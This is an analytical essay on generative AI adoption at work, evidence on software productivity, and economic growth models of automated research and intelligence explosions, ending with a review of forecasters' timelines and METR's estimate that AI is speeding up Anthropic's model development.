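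The table extends their comparison. The figures for generative AI come from their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and, for August 2026, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The later PC figures come from the NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* and the US Department of Labor.

| Time since launch | Workers using a computer | Workers using generative AI |
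| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | No survey | 31% (late 2024) |
| 3 years | 25% (1984) | 41% (late 2025) |
| 3½ years | No survey | 45% (spring 2026) |
| 3¾ years | No survey | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| 8 years | More than a third (1989) | |
| 12 years | Nearly half (1993) | |
| 20 years | 53.5% (2001) | |

After three years, generative AI adoption was 16 percentage points ahead of the PC's at the same stage. According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took.

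In a 2024 paper, Bick and his co-authors estimated generative AI use at work at 28% that August and called this similar to the PC's 25%. Their current series gives 33% for the same quarter, and the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes that generative AI spread faster at work than the PC did. The five-point revision is large enough to matter for a three-point gap, but not for a gap of 16 points.

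The drop of nearly five points in August 2026 is harder to explain. With roughly 3,500 employed respondents in each wave, chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The drop may reflect who answered the online survey that month, or some workers may have tried the tools and given them up.

The starting date also affects the result. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* starts the history of the PC with the microprocessor of 1971, which would add ten years to every PC figure in the table. More importantly, an office in 1984 had to buy a computer for each worker, whereas most office workers in 2022 already had a computer and an internet connection. Generative AI spread quickly partly because firms had spent 40 years installing the computers and networks it runs on. This supports LaTorra's conclusion but not his reason for it, which was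 that the new machines could invent.

### Trying it, using it and saving time

Many of the people in these figures use the tools infrequently. In the 2024 survey, about 11% of workers used generative AI every workday. TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years* describes a Gallup survey from autumn 2025, in which 12% used AI daily and almost half used it at least a few times a year. The surveys differ, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest a large rise in daily use.

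The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* tracks the working time involved. The last column comes from the Harvard tracker.

| Measure | Q3 2024 | Q2 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Hours saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

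Time savings therefore rose by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters. If workers had worked at their usual rate through all the saved time, generative AI would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That gain would be useful but too small to stand out in national productivity figures, which vary by more than that for other reasons.

The time savings are also concentrated among a small share of workers. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. They found that 45% used AI for work at least once a month, and another 10% had tried it only once or twice. A third said it saved them an hour or more a week, but half of the hours saved went to just 8% of workers. Among regular users, 83% of those with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67%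 of the rest. Employers may have trained the people with most to gain, so training probably explains only part of the difference.

Even within the same job, use is uneven. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but no task has an adoption rate above 70% among the people who do it. People who use it for one task tend to take it up for others, and the researchers suggest that workers have to learn the tool once before they can apply it widely. If so, use will deepen with experience, much as the returns to computers grew over several years in the firms Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied.

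Firms appear to be behind their employees in adopting AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, while 41% of workers used generative AI for work and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. Much of the difference arises because a shop with three employees and a bank with 100,000 each count as one firm. But a worker can also start using a chatbot in an afternoon without the employer changing anything, whereas electric motors took so long to adopt because employers had to make changes.

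### From code to working software

Programming is the best place to look for a shorter lag. Programmers adopted AI tools early, software doesn't need a factory, and each step of the work is recorded. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

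| Measure | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for colleagues to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output because a model may write longer programs. The gap between growth in commits and growth in releases is more informative. Coding activity rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%.

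Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between the two, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that follows. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions. At one or above, enough code could raise output without limit. For a single stage in which code (C) and human effort (H) have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means

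output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but output has a limit whatever the weights are. Hanson described this bottleneck in 1998, and there is now an estimate of how severe it is.

Releasing more software also doesn't guarantee that people will use more of it. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in some of the stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether many of them are poor or people need time to discover the good ones. The study leaves out most software that companies write for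 their own use or for other companies, where the gains might be larger.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 802 developers at one company that makes software for other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order.

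The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. But AI did not cause all of the doubling. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares each developer with coworkers in the same month, is a 46% gain. Other methods gave smaller and less certain figures. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted a tool and more as they used it more. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

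The extra work went to reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to check. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers later reversed about the same proportion of changes as before. That is reassuring, but twice as many changes still means roughly twice as many reversals, and some faults take longer than a few months to appear.

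Ten months is far shorter than Eder's seven years. The company had unusual advantages, including no limit on what developers could spend on AI, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. Pull requests are also an intermediate product, and the study doesn't measure whether customers got twice as much useful software. Judging by Demirer's figures, they probably didn't.

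Earlier evidence was much less favourable. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did some of their real tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough to include the possibility of no effect. METR considered the new estimate unreliable because many developers were withholding tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The original result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the tools, but it is still a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time they save.

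Some projects have shortened the building stage far more than these averages suggest. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of that work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

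If that estimate is right, building went three to seven times as fast. But rewrites are unusually easy to specify, because the old program already shows what the new one has to do. The old program also has users already, whereas developers of a new product have to find out what people want and attract them.

### Two readings of the national figures

None of this has produced a visible jump in US productivity. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That is well above the 1.2% annual growth of 1979 to 1997, but at the low end of the range for the past two years, when millions more people began using generative AI at work. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

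One interpretation is that the old lag persists because people have the tool but firms have not yet rearranged their work around it. The other is that the gains have already begun but the statistics do not yet show them. There are reasons to take the second seriously. National accounts value the software a firm writes for itself largely by what it cost to make, so if engineers produce twice as much for the same pay, measured output hardly changes. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, though they do not claim that AI caused it. Firms in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* also reported that AI was helping them produce more with their existing staff.

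The evidence favours a persistent lag. App downloads and ratings, which are measured independently of the national accounts, show the same weak response as the official figures. Workers' own reports of time saved also imply a gain too small to show up in the statistics, so there is no large missing benefit to explain. Those reports could be too low if they leave out work that agents do and nobody would otherwise have attempted, but the developers METR studied overestimated the time they saved.

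The two interpretations lead to different expectations. If Eder's seven-year lag applies and began with ChatGPT, the productivity gains should arrive around the end of 2029. If it began in 2025, when agents that could write whole pull requests came into use, they should arrive in 2032. Until then, productivity growth should stay near its recent range, releases should keep trailing commits, and new firms should gain more than old ones. If the statistics are merely late, revisions should raise the figures for 2025 and 2026, and growth should move clearly above its recent range by 2028 without a major reorganisation of firms.

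US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 14 years after the IBM PC came out. In an intermediate scenario, the closest to what LaTorra suggested, the gains from generative AI would come three times as fast, as its adoption did, and growth would pick up around the middle of 2027. For that to happen, machines would have to speed up the work that comes after the code is written. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to try this by handing much of its reviewing to AI. Software firms can make that change within months, but a drug company would still have to wait for its trials. Early gains should therefore appear first in software releases that people use, and only later, if at all, in output per hour across the economy.

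## What growth models say about automating invention

The deployment lag sets how long a new tool takes to pay off. Whether machines that invent would also make inventions arrive ever faster is a separate question. Economists approach it through an equation for the production of ideas:

new ideas per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the existing stock of ideas, or the level of technology. S is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the flow of new ideas, and at λ = 0.5 it increases the flow by only 41%. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, existing ideas help, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy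 ones.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ × S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the divisor grows as technology improves, so the same research effort yields slower growth. The table assumes that technology initially grows 2% a year and that research effort stays constant.

| φ | First doubling of technology | Second | Third | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 117 years | 933 years | 7,467 years | Fades quickly |
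| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | Fades slowly |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | Stays at 2% |
| 1.5 | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years | Explodes, with infinite technology after 100 years |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use λ = 1 and φ = −2, which they take from Bloom et al.'s work on falling research productivity. With those values, growth continues only while research effort keeps growing. If effort grows at a steady rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn ÷ (1 − φ), so sustaining 2% growth requires research effort to grow 6% a year.

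People can't increase research effort indefinitely, but machines might. Suppose machines did all the research, and each 1% improvement in technology added k% to their research effort. The exponent on A would then rise from φ to φ + kλ, and growth would explode if the sum exceeded 1. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, k would have to be more than 3. That condition is demanding but not absurd, since computers have improved far faster than technology in general.

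### When some research still needs people

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. How much automation speeds up research depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An abundant task can replace a scarce one if σ is above 1, but the scarce task limits total output if σ is below 1. Demirer and colleagues put σ at 0.25 for AI-written code and the human work that follows it.

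Suppose machines take over 90% of research tasks. Then

research output = [0.9 × M^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.1 × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

M is the output of each machine task, H is the output of each human task, and both start at 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.9/M + 0.1/H). The table gives research output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Machine speed on the 90% | Easy substitution (σ = 2) | Hard substitution (σ = 0.5), people keep to their old tasks | Hard substitution, everyone moves to the last 10% |
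| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 8.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 816 | 9.9 | 92 |
| 1 million times | 810,000 | 10 | 100 |

With easy substitution, a laboratory with machines a thousand times as fast could dismiss its human researchers and still produce 810 times as much as before. With hard substitution, even infinitely fast machines raise output only tenfold, or a hundredfold if all the researchers can do the remaining work. The hundredfold figure is optimistic, because someone who used to run experiments may not be good at choosing them.

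In the hard case, the limit depends heavily on the last few tasks. If people again moved to the remaining work, the limit would rise from 100 to 400 once machines could do 95% of tasks, and to 10,000 once they could do 99%.

Aghion and colleagues show that when substitution is hard and φ is below 1, a single jump of this kind raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, so it doesn't produce a singularity. The change in level could still be very large. With φ = −2 and research effort growing 6% a year, a sudden hundredfold increase in effort would make technology 4.4 times as advanced after ten years, compared with 1.2 times on the old trend. Growth would then fall back towards 2%.

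For growth to stay higher, machines have to keep taking over tasks. If σ is 0.5 and φ is −2, automating 3% of the remaining human tasks each year is enough to sustain 2% growth with a fixed number of researchers. Steady automation might therefore only replace the growth in research staff that sustained progress in the past, much as design software helped chip makers maintain their usual pace.

Once machines do every research task, output in the model of Aghion and colleagues can become infinite by a definite date if φ is above zero. They distinguish this from a milder explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output is finite on every date. Singularity forecasters don't always say which they expect.

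Bottlenecks could remain even then. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers had become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants had improved modestly and faced thermodynamic limits. If production needs both, the power plants eventually determine how fast it can grow. Companies would also have little reason to pay for research that still needed people if each invention made the last one obsolete almost immediately.

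### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson had made a similar case without equations in November 2008. On the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors to fund a set of tools for improving one another. Its staff would use each improved version to make the next, until the company could "take over the world". Hanson argued that sets of tools often help to improve one another, but that the gains usually run out quickly. He counted at most three times in history when such improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

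Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to UberTool. Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the mouse, proposed a rapidly improving set of computer tools in 1962. He correctly saw that computer tools could especially help improve one another, but his small team did not get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

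These posts open the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly enough into inventing. The mouse made the team a little faster, but human brains still did most of the inventing, and the tools did not improve those brains. An AI that improved its own design, by contrast, would be improving the inventor.

Yudkowsky is right that Engelbart's work is a poor test, since people were still the bottleneck. But even without that bottleneck, good ideas could become hard to find. As Aghion and colleagues put it, AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". Lenat's EURISKO is slight evidence for Hanson's view, since it could revise its own rules but found few valuable new ones in mathematics.

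### Can software improve itself on the same chips?

Yudkowsky's argument should work best for AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that can do all AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then improve the software again. They use evidence from past progress to argue that this loop could overcome diminishing returns.

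The key number is r = λ ÷ (1 − φ), roughly how many times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research put into it. Above 1, progress accelerates on fixed hardware. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the later ones would go as follows:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Progress fades |
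| 1.0 | The same | One doubling every six months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Explosion within 4.6 years |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | Explosion within 1.7 years |

A value of r slightly above 1 is weak support for a sudden explosion, because an explosion in the mathematical sense can begin slowly and real software would reach some limit before it became infinitely good. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also includes the distance to that limit, the initial speed-up from automation and the losses from adding parallel workers.

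AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition changes if computing power is fixed. In the table, γ (gamma) is the weight of computing in research, and the example uses φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

| Can thought replace computing? | Condition for an explosion | In the example |
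| --- | --- | --- |
| Easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ above 1 | 1.3, so yes |
| To a middling degree (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ above 1 | 0.9, so no |
| With difficulty (σ below 1) | φ above 1 | 0.5, so no |

The last condition is very hard to meet, because if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could already cause explosive growth.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But the AI models also grew, and the price of a near-full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically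 indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that thought cannot replace large experiments at all.

We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which is one of the things they needed to measure.

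Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the experiments could speed up as well. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality. But if they always have to experiment on something close to the newest model, the experiments won't speed up, because a better algorithm improves that model without reducing the compute a full-scale run needs.

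In tests of choosing which experiments to run, Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts with less than half the computing, so better thinking substituted for computing. This favours the higher estimate, but only for tasks that can be done on one chip in 40 hours. Nobody has shown the same substitution for training runs that occupy much of a laboratory's hardware.

Newer analyses find other places where the loop could weaken. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to shortages of data, human labour and computing for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it gets more research from the same computing, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If those tasks are the bottleneck, only the second effect speeds up research much, as the 90% example shows. The paper's model leaves out shortages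 of computing for experiments and training, so it can't show whether they would stop an intelligence explosion.

In the third analysis, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard models implausibly let research go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Some steps have to wait for others, so no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes.

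There is therefore a limit to how much research effort a field can use at once. If better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise that limit as fast as machine researchers multiply, the usual explosion still happens. If they raise it more slowly, the explosion comes later, or growth may rise without accelerating indefinitely. The limit also casts doubt on the hundredfold example above, in which technology more than quadruples in ten years.

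### Automating research or automating everything

The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation rather than from research and development. Much research involves physical work and a wide mix of skills, so a system that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too, and those jobs make up far more of the economy.

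Trammell and Korinek give some theoretical support for this view. In their review of the economics, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Neither point rules out a burst of progress in AI software, which could happen inside laboratories while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

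*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two routes. In their model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if machines take over further tasks quickly enough.

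Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth from a model in which every task is essential. They set σ at 0.3 and estimate that better machines raised productivity mainly by taking on more kinds of work. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving as they did, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost.

The model also limits how much AI can raise current output. If machines became infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work, roughly the share that Jones and Tonetti assign to cognitive labour, total output would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5, it would rise by 50%.

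Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures in which automation speeds up the search for ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the past pattern of automation in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second future, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

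The difference between six years and about four decades comes mainly from how quickly machines take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti reasonably base their rates on history, but those rates could be badly wrong if general-purpose AI spreads to new tasks faster than earlier machines did. Their historical record is also rough, because it relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when.

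Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously people take weak links. The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds, since Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once machines can do everything. But they can't tell from history whether any tasks will always need people, so they try three possibilities.

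### Nordhaus's tests

National statistics can show whether an explosion in growth has begun. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. His argument depends on whether information can replace labour, energy and materials. If it can't, ever cheaper computing eventually stops mattering to the economy. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and machines improving 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

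Nordhaus looked for six signs of this process in American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows three of them, along with other measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. Its ratings in the table are from July 2026.

| Sign | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous, with an elasticity near 1 | Not tracked |
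| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, but about 100 years from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, but more than 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures hide rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

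Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His projected dates deserve less weight than his yes-or-no results because he got the dates by extending slow trends, which is a particularly poor way to predict when an acceleration will happen. Nordhaus himself calls such projections "primitive".

Of the Stanford lab's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees nothing decisive overall. The two strong ratings compare recent figures with a range centred on the 2010 level, so an indicator can be rated strong just because it was already rising before modern AI. Growth in output and productivity, which would be more direct evidence, remains near its usual range.

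These tests would also give little warning of the process that Eth and Davidson describe, because AI software could improve very quickly inside a few companies before national output changed much.

### What would have to be measured

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. The models above also require estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find and how many researchers can usefully work at once.

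| Quantity | What it decides | Current evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ for the whole economy | How much extra research steady growth requires | Research productivity has clearly fallen; −2 is a rough estimate |
| r for AI software | Whether software progress can accelerate on fixed chips | Close enough to 1 that either answer is possible |
| σ between thought and computing | Whether a shortage of chips stops that acceleration | Estimates of 2.58 and about zero from the same companies |
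| σ between tasks in the economy | How much the remaining human work holds back output | Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, but future technology could change it |
| Share of tasks machines can do, and how fast it grows | When human bottlenecks disappear | Good data for some coding and experiments, little for judgement or physical work |
| Limit on parallel research | How quickly extra machine researchers can produce results | Almost none |

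The fourth row is easy to confuse with Nordhaus's elasticity, which measures how easily capital as a whole can replace labour as a whole. That elasticity can be near 1 even when each individual task is hard to do without. Machines replace labour partly by taking over tasks, so the two figures are consistent.

Laboratories could improve the evidence on several rows fairly soon. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when additional agents stop helping. Varying each group's computing power as well would show whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. The test would need to include large training runs, because the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu lead to opposite conclusions about them.

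## How forecasters have used automated research in their dates

Economists can leave these quantities unspecified, but a forecaster who wants a date has to estimate them or leave them out, and the best-known forecasts of the 2000s left them out.

### From computing trends to feedback

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil put the singularity at around 2045 and predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the 2045 date.

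1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ operations a second.
2. The world by then spends $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new computers perform at least 10²⁶ operations a second, about as many as all human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ operations a second, and each year's new computers have a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil called only the third step a singularity. AI Impacts objects that the factor of a billion looks arbitrary, since matching all human brains in the early 2030s ought to be disruptive enough. A billionfold gain in 13 to 15 years requires prices to halve every five or six months. At Eder's rate of one halving every 18 months, the gain would take 45 years, moving the singularity to the late 2070s.

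Computing is already behind this schedule. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on the average AI chip bought about 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16 bits, a thousandth of what Kurzweil expected it to buy by the early 2030s. If the price of computing keeps halving every 1.7 years, as it did from 2023 to 2025, $1,000 will buy that much in about 2043.

Kurzweil's calculation has no separate term for machine-driven invention. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, using scanning tools whose resolution doubled every year. He also expected AI to improve itself, but that could not make the first human-level machine arrive sooner. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) tests a related claim from 2001, that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021. Kurzweil attributes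 this to GDP leaving out most of the value of free digital products.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replaced the brain's running speed with the computing needed to train an AI system. Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors" dated transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, by when somebody could afford the training:

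S × C ≥ R ÷ A

S is the amount a developer will spend on one training run, C is the number of operations a dollar buys, R is the number of operations needed with 2020 methods, and A is the improvement in methods since 2020. Estimates of R ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, based on one human upbringing, to about 10⁴¹, based on the whole of evolution. The median date was around 2050. The forecast now included better methods, but it assumed that A would follow a fixed trend regardless of how capable AI became.

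Tom Davidson removed that restriction in a 2023 report for the same organisation. In his model, more computing and better methods let AI do a larger share of tasks, including research on chips and AI software. That research raises C and A, which lets AI do still more tasks. Davidson gets a date by simulating this feedback year by year. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

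### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, included feedback from automated research in a scenario and then in a series of models. In the scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company automates most of its research by mid-2027 and progresses ten times as fast as it would without AI.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

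By August the group preferred to forecast from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they extrapolate uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. The simplest version is

months left = T × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and T is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for T. The table shows the date these inputs give, counting from mid-August 2026, and how it shifts when one input at a time is replaced with another figure that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions.

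| Assumption | Months left | Full automation of coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32-fold uplift needed | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of only 1.04 today | 44 | Spring 2030 |

As in Eder's formula, the threshold sits inside a logarithm, so it affects the forecast date much less than the rate of improvement does. That rate came largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The forecasters allowed for some exaggeration, which was wise because developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

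Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same date. But the methods are not fully independent, because one person guessed the inputs to all three. Another problem with the revenue method is that the industry's growth rate can rise even when no company's does. Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The industry's growth rate therefore rises as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total.

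In August the group also judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Three months later, mainly because of METR's estimate for Anthropic, it concluded that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### How METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, carried out the investigation at Anthropic over 11 weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on models, computing, staff and AI use.

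The public part of the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounds this to about twice as fast and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative for this guess, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

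The measured part is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the estimate may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

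The shape of the curve is also disputed. Anthropic's Mythos models are much larger than their predecessors, so their arrival could have caused a single jump in scores rather than a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this reading defensible for the public models, but not once METR's data on unreleased models are included. A commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the old slope, also fits quite well.

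Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even a modest overall acceleration would imply that AI helps researchers a great deal. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

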